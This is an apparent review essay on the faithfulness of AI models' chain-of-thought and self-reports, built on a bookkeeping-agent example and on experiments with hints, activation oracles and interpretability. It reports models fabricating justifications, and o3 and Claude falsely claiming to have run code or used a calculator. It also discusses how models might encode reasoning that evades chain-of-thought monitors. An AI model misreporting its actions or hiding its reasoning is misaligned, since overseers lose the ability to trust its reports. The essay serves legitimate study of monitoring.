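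On the harder GPQA questions, stopping early saved at most 30%, and more of the reasoning seemed genuine. Models backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the classifier's prediction also shifted a lot. This is evidence that such passages reflect real changes in the model's state rather than just a learned style. It also fits Garcia's finding that models rarely settle on an answer early in arithmetic problems, which they cannot answer from memory.

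Agents may settle on actions early too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. The classifier read the hidden state just before the first reasoning token and achieved an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on two sets of tasks. The reasoning may still have contributed to the choice. Whether a request needs a tool is often obvious from the request, so the classifier may have detected features of the prompt that would also lead careful reasoning to the same choice.

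The researchers therefore added or subtracted a vector associated with calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed 11% to 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the change. A vector from an unrelated decision reversed none. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was a volume control, one of the models normally replied that it could not play music. With the vector added, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so.

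Researchers added a vector to Qwen3 4B that made it call a tool. On the first set of tasks, two judges agreed on how to classify 58 of these cases. In 53 of them, the model justified the call with invented facts, settings or user wishes, and its chain of thought did not mention the vector. However, the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning, so the reasoning may have helped to produce the choice to call the tool. The experiment shows that a chain of thought can justify a choice that had a different cause, but not that the model had made an irreversible choice before it began to write.

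### Informative though unfaithful

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be useful even though people should not take it at face value. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that a model cannot do internally. A model can take in a simple hint, such as "the answer is C", in one pass through its layers, so it does not need the scratchpad. A complicated plan to sabotage a project probably does require it, and the model would then have to write some of the plan down.

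METR tested this by giving models clues of varying difficulty to mathematics problems that they had failed in all of ten attempts without a clue. The answers were integers rather than multiple-choice letters, so a lucky guess was very unlikely, and a model that solved a problem with a clue must have used it. One clue was an email exchange about a brainteaser, and the answer to the problem was 4 more than the answer to the brainteaser.

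METR then compared two standards of faithfulness. A chain of thought meets the strict standard if the model acknowledges that it used a clue. It meets the relaxed standard if the model either acknowledges the clue or writes out every major step of working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 because of a dream, added 7 and got 23. This chain of thought fails the strict standard because it falsely attributes the calculation to a dream, but it meets the relaxed one because it includes every major step.

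The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with complex clues, but they almost never failed by the relaxed one. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without a chain of thought, and found three that were plausibly unfaithful.

In a second test, OpenAI's o3 tried to tell whether a model had used a clue. o3 saw the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It still identified about 99% of the runs that used a clue when the clue was so simple that the model did not need to write about it. This is the strongest evidence that a reader can detect a clue's influence even from an unfaithful chain of thought.

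METR's aim is closer to what many researchers call monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect the behaviour they are looking for. This seems a better target for supervision than faithfulness. Researchers can measure it by arranging for a model to misbehave and counting how often a monitor notices, whereas they have no complete record of the model's computation against which to check faithfulness. A monitor can also detect misbehaviour when the chain of thought isn't candid, as long as it contains enough evidence.

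These results have limits. The models often ignored clues, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues, which may also have encouraged them to mention them. Modest attempts to make the models disguise their reasoning did not change the findings, but training could reward disguise. Roger and Greenblatt have shown that models can encode reasoning in text that people cannot interpret. False alarms would also be a problem where misbehaviour is rare, as they are in detecting injected concepts. If one run in a thousand used a clue, only about one in 39 of o3's alarms would be correct.

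Anthropic's reports describe a more basic problem with hint tests. Its newer models use planted hints much less often, which leaves few cases to study. The company has said it has no viable dedicated test to replace these tests.

METR's argument is also weakest for simple outside causes. When a model uses a clue to solve a very hard problem, a reader can tell because the model hasn't shown enough work to justify its answer. But the accounts agent needs little processing to copy "overdue" from a list of late payers, and the empty payment field is a good reason for the same conclusion. Its chain of thought would look normal to any monitor, so only rerunning the agent without the list could reveal the cause.

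## Are a model's later accounts of its reasoning and actions accurate?

The bookkeeper could also ask the agent, after it has finished, whether last month's list of late payers affected its decision. The agent would probably answer fluently, as people do when asked about the causes of their choices. Psychologists have long compared people's answers with the actual causes.

### People's explanations of their choices

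*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

Another of their experiments works much like a hint test. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but hardly any mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about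 a third said the pairs had probably had an effect. These answers were also unreliable, because for some words nobody reported an influence, while for others many more students reported one than the pairs had probably influenced.

An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier is closer to the accounts agent's situation, because some participants had seen two things that might have influenced them. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. If people hadn't found this solution after several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when questioned persistently. Maier had first shown some participants a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he knew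 from earlier tests to be useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the moving cord had not.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind, so their reports are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. If the agent answers the same way, it will tell the bookkeeper that it based its decision on the payment record, whether it actually used the record or the list.

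If reports come from judgments of plausibility, outsiders should be able to make those judgments equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read the file said how much such a detail would influence them. The researchers found each detail's actual effect by comparing ratings from participants whose files did and did not include it.

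| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The participants were accurate only about intelligence, where most people agree on what should count, and the observers were just as accurate there (.98). Tests of privileged access make the same comparison between a model and an outsider.

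The evidence is weaker than it looks from these figures. Each correlation was calculated from only five averages, one for each detail. Each participant read only one version of the file, so nobody could measure what influenced her in particular, and some participants may have reported their own reasons correctly. Critics also argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the Bellows experiment found evidence that participants had access to their mental processes.

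Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that people might report more accurately if someone interrupted them at the moment of choosing. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data when researchers combine them with other evidence. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats the disagreement as typical of a polarised debate about introspection. It is well established that people can give a confident, plausible but false explanation, but less clear how often they do so outside experiments designed to produce such errors.

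### How a model says it added two numbers

A language model learns to explain itself largely from explanations that people have written, so plausible accounts should be easy for it to produce. In a simple case from 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, then traced which features inside the model had contributed to its correct answer, "95".

The model had used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

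When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to get 9, which is the method schools teach. The model did process the last digits separately, as this account implies. But the account also describes a carried 1 and a column of tens, where the trace shows a rough estimate of the whole sum. The world claim, that 36 and 59 make 95, is true, but the occurrence and causal claims are at least partly false.

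The researchers think this happens because the model learns the two abilities separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learns to add through whatever internal changes make its answers more accurate. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the method. The result fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory well, since someone who had never seen inside the model would probably have guessed that it carried the 1.

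One sum cannot show how often this happens, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model by current standards. The question was also ambiguous, because a teacher who asks "How did you get that?" often wants a method that justifies the answer, and the school method does justify 95. A fairer test would ask explicitly about the model's actual computation, although a model that has never learned to describe this computation might still give the same reply.

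### How heavily did each attribute count?

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues measured how accurate such reports were across many decisions, mostly about external things such as homes, loans and holidays. They invented preferences, trained models to choose according to them, and then asked the models what the preferences were.

Each option had five attributes, and each attribute had a weight between −100 and 100. The value of an option was the weighted sum

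V(o) = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅,

where oᵢ is the option's score on attribute i, converted to a common scale, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The correct choice was the option with the higher value.

Suppose only two attributes of a home count, floor area with a weight of 50 and ceiling height with a weight of −60. Home A scores 0.9 for area and 0.8 for ceiling height, and home B scores 0.6 and 0.1. Then

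V(A) = 50 × 0.9 − 60 × 0.8 = −3

V(B) = 50 × 0.6 − 60 × 0.1 = 24,

so the model should choose B. Common sense would suggest A, which is larger and has higher ceilings. The weights also show why B wins. Its smaller area costs it 15 points, but its lower ceilings gain it 42. A model that explained its choice by the low ceilings would be giving the right reason, and one that praised B's floor area would be giving a wrong one.

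The researchers drew the weights at random for 100 fictional choosers, such as Macbeth, who was always buying a flat, and Thor, who was always buying a refrigerator. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser, without showing them the weights. To find the weights the trained models actually used, they had the models make new choices and fitted a statistical model to those choices. These weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 and .87.

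In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models similar pairs of options and asked only how heavily each attribute counted, so the models had no record of choices in their context from which to work out the answer. For self-report training, they then gave the models the correct attribute weights for 50 of the choosers and tested the models on the other 50.

| Reports compared with | Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
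|---|---|---|---|
| Weights learned from the choices | Original models, which had not seen the choices | .10 | −.01 |
| Weights learned from the choices | Before self-report training | .54 | .50 |
| Weights learned from the choices | After self-report training | .74 | .75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not trained | Before self-report training | .46 | .40 |
| Preferences the researchers had not trained | After self-report training | .71 | .70 |

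A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and a correlation of .74 means that they account for about 55%. The best comparable result for people is about .80, which suggests that people sometimes explain their choices better than the shoppers did.

The first two rows are good evidence that the models could put into words something they had learned about the new preferences, because the weights were random and common sense could not have helped the models guess them. But the rows do not show that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices may also have given the models a tendency to state matching weights without examining how they were choosing, and take no position on which explanation is right.

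The last two rows matter more in practice, since most of a model's preferences are not installed on purpose, but they are harder to interpret. If a model has to choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, its preferences reflect what it assumes such a person would like. A second model might make the same assumptions and guess the first model's preference weights just as well. The study did not include such an observer, so it cannot show that the models had privileged access to their preferences.

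The reports also describe standing preferences, not individual decisions. The accounts agent's equivalent would be a statement of how heavily it generally weighs the list of late payers against the payment record. If that statement were accurate, the bookkeeper could combine it with the facts of account 4417, as in the example of the two homes, and calculate what had probably decided the case, even if the agent didn't remember the decision.

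### Training a model to explain its own computation

A more direct question for the agent is whether its answer would have changed without the list. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer such questions. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending in a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and what it became. They then trained a copy of the model to predict both results from the question and the hint.

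In a second task, the explainer had to predict whether replacing part of the model's hidden state would change its answer, and if so to what. For example, the researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of".

| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing the hint, fully correct | Effect of replacing the hidden state, fully correct |
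|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B did very poorly at predicting whether its answers depended on hints. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for the answer to change in about half. After training on the same examples as Llama, it made these predictions much more accurately than Llama did.

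Training changed the Qwen3-8B that gives the explanations but not the Qwen3-8B that answered the questions, so the trained model is not quite explaining itself. Its advantage over Llama also may not depend on explaining the same model. In a third task, the explainers described what kinds of input activate particular features of Llama 3.1 8B. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2, a difference too small to matter, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does better the more its hidden states resemble those of the model it explains.

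In the hint task, the trained copy might also succeed by simulating how it would answer without the hint, as Binder and colleagues' models may have done, instead of remembering what happened. That might be enough for the bookkeeper, who wants to know whether the list made a difference, but she can find that out by deleting the list and running the agent again. A trained explainer would be most useful if she had thousands of decisions to check. Li and colleagues say people should still validate such explanations by stricter methods when the stakes are high.

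### Reports that follow a tool's description

If models report what is plausible, changing only what sounds plausible should be able to change their reports. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested this with four commercial models from 2025. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each tool call, they also had to describe their current state and rate its unpleasantness from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They gave these reports during the task, not afterwards, which rules out memory failure as an explanation.

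In some runs, the models also had a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state. It only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. In other runs, they had a tool for checking the system's status, which always returned a message saying that everything was working normally. Neither tool made the task possible. The table gives the average change in the rating between a call to each tool and the next call.

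| Model | After the "reset" tool | After the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The "reset" tool lowered the rating by an average of 1.17 points across all four models. The effect was small in GPT-5.1, whose ratings already averaged only about 2 and could not fall much further.

Szeider then varied the tool's description and its message separately. With the original description and a plainer message, ratings fell by 1.29 points, so the description was enough to produce the whole effect. With the original message and a plainer description, ratings fell by 0.90 points in Claude, 0.63 in Grok and 1.61 in Gemini, but did not fall in GPT-5.1. The plainer description still included the promise of "a fresh start", so this comparison probably understates how much the description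 matters.

The effect was also hard to suppress. Szeider told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should report only on whether their submissions were succeeding. The ratings of Gemini and Grok still fell after they used the tool. Claude never used it under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

The models decided when to use the tools, which weakens this evidence. A model might use the "reset" tool when its rating was unusually high, and an unusually high rating often falls anyway. The comparison with the status tool makes this less likely to explain the whole effect but does not rule it out, because a model might check the status when its rating was closer to normal. The models' verbal descriptions of their state also changed less clearly than their ratings. Positive labels such as "hopeful" rose only from 34.5% to 39.4%, and the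 overall change was not statistically significant.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models' states may have stayed the same while the reports changed to fit the description, or the description may have changed the states, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. The second possibility deserves some weight because whatever a model reads alters its hidden state, so an accurate report of that state might change too. On either interpretation, a falling rating does not mean the task is going better.

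Here, the reports changed with the text, although the tool did nothing. In the reverse case of the two ledgers, the tool led to different records, but the text and the report stayed the same. In both cases the report follows the text, even when the text is a poor guide to what the tool does.

### Confidence and competence

Statements of confidence raise a similar problem. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let nine small and medium-sized models reason about a question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or a sentence denying it to the end of the reasoning. Continuing from there, the models either answered the question themselves or asked to use a tool, such as a search.

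The models asked for the tool more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models that the researchers accessed through commercial services, the difference was 53 to 70 points. So a single sentence can strongly affect what a model does next.

The researchers also checked whether the sentences changed the right decisions, using their earlier record of which questions each model could answer without help. They counted a change as right if it led the model to seek help with a question it had got wrong alone, or to answer by itself a question it had got right. In the median case, only 42% of the changes were right, about 2 percentage points more than if the same number of decisions had been changed at random.

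The researchers wrote the sentences, so the experiment does not measure whether the models' own statements of confidence are accurate, and Saxena and Upadhyay do not present it as a test of introspection. A model might be able to predict that it was likely to fail and still follow a sentence to the contrary. The researchers also recorded only one attempt by each model at each question, so their measure of what each model could do is somewhat noisy.

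The result is still a reason for caution about later reports, because the models gave considerable weight to a first-person sentence they had not written. If the accounts agent's stored reasoning contained the words "I am sure about this one", its later statement that it had been sure might come from reading that sentence. The bookkeeper could not treat the later statement as a second piece of evidence that the account was overdue.

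### Actions that never took place

Models also report on their actions, such as running a program or opening a file. In April 2025 Transluce, a research organisation, described conversations in which an early version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to do so. In one, it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer.

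In a simpler example from the Anthropic researchers who studied addition, Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423 for a calculation and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers' trace showed no sign of a real computation, and they think the model was probably guessing, although their method could have missed one.

These claims resemble Gemini's statement that it had read its poem aloud. They may also come from imitating people, who have usually used a computer or calculator when they report such numbers. The problem may be worse when the software has dropped the model's earlier reasoning. An honest answer about where a number came from would then be "I don't know", but such answers are probably rarer in the training text than accounts of running a program.

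False reports of this kind are much easier to detect than false reports about reasoning, because the software that carries out a model's tool calls can keep a log. Let R be the set of actions that the agent reports and L the set of actions in the log. Then

invented actions = R \ L

omitted actions = L \ R,

where R \ L means everything in R that is not in L. Suppose the accounts agent says that it queried the ledger, checked the bank statement and marked the account overdue. The log shows that it queried the ledger, marked the account overdue and sent the customer an email. The agent has invented the check of the bank statement and left out the email. It could also misreport the result of an action that did take place, for instance by saying that the ledger showed two missed payments instead of one. The log would expose this too if it included what each tool returned.

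If the agent has no tool that can open bank statements, the list of its tools is enough to show, even without a log, that it did not check one. In contrast, Plunkett and colleagues had to observe 50 new choices by each fictional chooser to check whether a reported weight was right, and the Anthropic researchers had to trace a model's internal computation to check its account of a single sum.

The check works less well when the agent's words do not clearly describe an external action. "I double-checked the total" might mean that it called a calculator twice or only that it reread the text, and rereading leaves nothing in the log. The log can also lack detail. If an agent runs one program that opens, changes and deletes files, the log may record only that the program ran. Users of commercial products often cannot see the log, so they depend on the developer to make the comparison or to display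 each tool call.

A complete log would still not answer the bookkeeper's original question. It can show that the agent received the payment record before it marked the account, but not that it marked the account because of the record. If the log contains only the name "ledger", it also won't show which branch's ledger the agent used.

### A laptop that does not exist

o3 had not run any code on a MacBook Pro, so its claim to have done so was false. This differs from being wrong about what its words referred to, since there was no laptop for them to refer to. In the case of the two ledgers, both sets of records exist, and the difficulty is to establish which of them the agent's words concern. o3's claim was still easy to understand, because the MacBook Pro is a real kind of computer and anyone can see what would have made the claim true.

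A missing referent can be a bigger problem when the content of a thought depends on it. On Boghossian's Dry Earth, there is no liquid for "water" to refer to, so an externalist has to explain what people there are thinking when they use the word, or whether they are having the thought they seem to have. The missing laptop doesn't raise this problem because, whatever o3 was representing when it wrote the sentence, it could use words for laptops and programs that already had their ordinary referents.

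The difference also affects what we can conclude when an object doesn't exist. Suppose a customer's letter mentions account 9999, which the company never opened, and the agent considers whether that account is overdue. If it later says "I queried account 9999 and found a payment", the report must be false, because neither the account nor the payment existed. The bookkeeper can confirm this from the company's list of accounts.

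But if the agent says "I was considering account 9999", the report may be true. People can think about a planet that astronomers wrongly predicted, even though they cannot land on it. Some externalists would answer that you can't have a thought about a particular thing unless it exists, so the agent only seemed to be having one. Checking the list of accounts won't settle that disagreement. It also won't show whether the agent was considering the account at all or made up the report afterwards. To find that out, the bookkeeper would need evidence about what was going on inside the model when it read the letter.

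## Can interpretability methods establish what a model's thought was about?

To find out whether the agent was considering account 9999 when it read the letter, the bookkeeper would need a record of the agent's thoughts that does not depend on its later reports. Interpretability researchers study models' internal computations to explain what the models do, and some of these researchers' methods could supply parts of such a record.

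### Thought logging

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes what a complete record would contain. A thought-logging system would take the computational facts about a model, such as its weights, activations, inputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. From these it would produce a running list of the model's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition. For the accounts agent, part of the log might read:

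Goal: mark every overdue account.

Judgment (credence 0.95): the ledger shows no payment for account 4417.

Judgment (credence 0.9): account 4417 is overdue.

Action: mark account 4417.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A log of active concepts would be less useful, because "4417", "payment" and "overdue" could all be active whether the agent judged the account to be overdue or not overdue. Chalmers would also like the log to link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped to produce it. The log would need those links to provide evidence about the causal claim as well as the occurrence claim.

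He does not assume that models have minds. Even a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature in the sense he needs.

### Information and use

A researcher who writes "the ledger shows no payment" in a log of a model's thoughts needs a reason to think that some activation has that content. According to Chalmers, most theories of mental content rely on one or both of two principles. On the information principle, a state represents what it carries information about, meaning what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. On the use principle, a state represents what the resulting processing and behaviour are directed at.

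In a 2023 experiment, researchers studied a network trained on the board game Othello. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell whether there was a black tile on a given square. The probe succeeded, which showed that the activations carried information about the square. When the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Both principles therefore support the conclusion that the pattern represented the tile's colour.

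They can also favour different contents, as in this invented case. Suppose a pattern in the agent's hidden state is active exactly when a record's payment field is blank. Of 1,000 blank fields, 700 belong to customers who have not paid and 300 to customers whose payments the bank is still processing. The pattern correlates perfectly with blank fields but imperfectly with non-payment, so the information principle favours the content "the payment field is blank". But the agent responds to the pattern by marking the account overdue and drafting a reminder, which favours "this customer has not paid". Someone trying to correct the agent would want to know whether, in the 300 cases, it was right about the record but drew a bad inference, as the first reading implies, or had a false belief about the customer, as the second implies.

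The information principle also needs a period over which to measure the correlation. Some theories use the environment in which the system learned, and others use its present one. If a developer trained the agent on northern records and the company then connected it to southern ones, its states might still represent northern accounts under the first kind of theory, but southern accounts under the second. Examining the activations would not show which theory was correct.

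### Existing methods as thought logs

Chalmers thinks probes make some progress towards thought logging but have serious limitations. Researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition, so they will not discover a thought they did not anticipate. They also need to know when the proposition is true, which is easy on an Othello board but much harder in ordinary life. It is also unclear how to extend the method from beliefs to goals. A 2024 study reduced the first problem by training probes for names and countries, and another probe to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes could decode propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

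The chain of thought avoids some of these problems because it is already in sentences, which may include goals and probabilities. Its main fault, according to Chalmers, is that it is often unfaithful, as the hint tests suggest. It also leaves out much of what happens inside the model, and it helps little with systems that do not reason in text.

A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, raises a more general objection. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that incompatible interpretations of a person can fit all the evidence equally well. When the agent marks an account overdue, it may believe that the customer has not paid and want accurate books, or it may believe that the customer has paid and want to collect the money twice. Further evidence would normally rule out one of these interpretations, but the objection is that some incompatible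 interpretations might fit all possible evidence, including evidence about the agent's internal organisation. A thought log would then partly reflect the interpreter's choices.

The objection applies most directly to theories in which having a belief is nothing more than being best interpreted as having it. It is less of a problem for the bookkeeper's question about the two ledgers, because there is a definite fact about which ledger the tool opened. The only difficulty is that this fact lies outside the model.

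### Turning activations into sentences

Some methods use a language model to describe activations in words. *Patchscopes* (2024) inserts a hidden state from one prompt into another. For example, researchers might replace a blank in a prompt that asks for a country's currency with the state a model computes for "United States", and see whether the model continues with "dollar". This requires no training when the same model produces the state and describes it.

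An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a question preceded by placeholder tokens and add one activation to the hidden state at each placeholder:

h' = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where h is the oracle's own hidden state, v is the activation from the other model, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h. The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples, in which they had to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, or predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

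An oracle may answer by reconstructing the text that the other model was reading, rather than by reporting what that model was thinking. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, with questions about facts such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. They compared Patchscopes and a trained describer with the same model answering from the original text, without activations.

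| Model | Trained describer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Activations gave no overall advantage, so success on these questions does not show that a method reveals anything beyond the input. In another experiment, Li and colleagues found that when the describer had information the other model lacked, it often based its answers on that information.

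The result of Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word test is harder to explain this way. They used 20 models trained to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word was not in the prompts, and the oracle had never seen activations from models trained to keep secrets. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This is good evidence that the oracle can read something more than the text. However, it was still wrong about four times in five, and it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

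Investigators who can list the possible answers can get more accurate results by having an oracle score each candidate word directly. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026), this improved accuracy for all four oracles tested, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other measures of confidence did.

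An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept was absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an activation and whether the oracle can put it into words. The agent might have been considering account 9999 even if the oracle did not mention it.

Natural language autoencoders describe a studied model's activations in words, without prepared questions. One model writes the description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions are readable and informative, but they also make demonstrably false claims about the text the studied model was reading, and further training does not make these errors less frequent. An accurate reconstruction therefore does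 not guarantee that every detail in the description is true.

### Which contents can a model report?

These methods may find information that a model could not report itself. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary published on 6 July, introduces research on the difference by comparison with people, who can describe only a small part of what their brains are doing. The study itself, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the hidden state would affect the final hidden states for the current and later tokens, then average the result over a thousand prompts:

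J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

Multiplying a hidden state by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. These are the words the state tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the list before the model answered. They swapped the component for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model said it had thought of rugby. They then took vectors for whole concepts, computed much as in concept injection, and split each into two parts: one that the lens could express in a few words, and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Most of a concept's representation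 therefore has little effect on whether the model can name it.

A model may also be able to report a content that did not produce the behaviour it is explaining. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and found "Spanish" in the lens whatever the task was. When they replaced it with "French", the model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, so it must have used some other representation of the language for that task. If it had said "I continued in Spanish because I noticed that the passage was Spanish", it might really have noticed this, but the report would have relied on a different representation from the one that guided the writing.

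Asking a model about information can make that information reportable. In passages with lines of fixed width, the model broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared and determined the answer. The bookkeeper's question might similarly lead the agent to form a reportable reason that played no part, in that form, in its original decision.

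In its basic version, the lens finds only concepts with single-token names, which may exclude "account 4417", and it produces lists of words rather than propositions.

### Does the report come from the same computation as the decision?

The case of the Spanish passages suggests that researchers can test a report without reading it, by checking whether the report and the decision depend on the same parts of the model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) developed such a test in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They used the method of Plunkett and colleagues, who had trained models on fictional characters' choices but could not tell whether the models' reports came from examining how the models made their own choices.

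1. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on choices by 100 characters. An early version already chose well, but its reports correlated only about .25 with the preferences behind its choices. In a later version the correlation was .83, although nobody had trained the model to report.
2. They added a small set of trainable weights, an adapter, to each version and trained it on the choices of one new character. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both chose well but only the one on the later version reported accurately.
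3. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and how much it contributed to the reports.
4. They compared the two lists of scores, a and b, by their cosine similarity, S = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

If an adapter had three parts, with scores of (4, 3, 0) for choosing and (4, 0, 3) for reporting, S would be 16/25, or 0.64. If reporting depended only on the third part, S would be 0.

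The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). Both tasks relied most on layer 38, except that choosing relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate adapters. The researchers then kept only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. Accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer groups of weights than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of their effect.

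The scores of the two groups overlap, so the test cannot yet classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues regard high similarity as evidence that a report is accurate, but do not regard low similarity as strong evidence that it is inaccurate. An adapter might also report correctly through an unrelated mechanism. Every accurate adapter was applied to the later version of the model and every inaccurate one to the early version, so another change between the versions might explain part of the difference between the groups. When the researchers compared 100 characters within the early version alone, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only about .20, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero.

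Even so, this is the most direct test so far of whether a report has the same source as the decision it describes. If it worked for the accounts agent, it could support the causal claim that the payment record, not the list of late payers, led to the mark. It could not support the reference claim, because a decision and a report produced by exactly the same mechanisms would get the same score whether the record came from the northern or the southern ledger.

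### Evidence from outside the model

When the northern and southern records are identical, the model's activations are too, so every method described so far must give the same result for both, however much the method is improved. For example, an oracle that scores "northern" and "southern" would give "northern" the same score in every run.

Chalmers recognises the problem and suggests including facts about the environment in the input to a thought log, or recording only narrow content where those facts are unavailable. He notes that it may be hard to specify the relevant facts in advance. Specifying them is hard in the case of water but much easier in the case of a tool, because somebody connected the tool to a particular system and software can record the connection.

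A useful entry in the tool log might read:

09:14 | tool: ledger | connected to: northern accounts database | record: 4417, version 12

The third item matters most because, if the log contained only the name "ledger", someone investigating the next day might look up the current setting, find the southern database, and attribute the decision to the wrong branch. A dated history of the settings would prevent this mistake.

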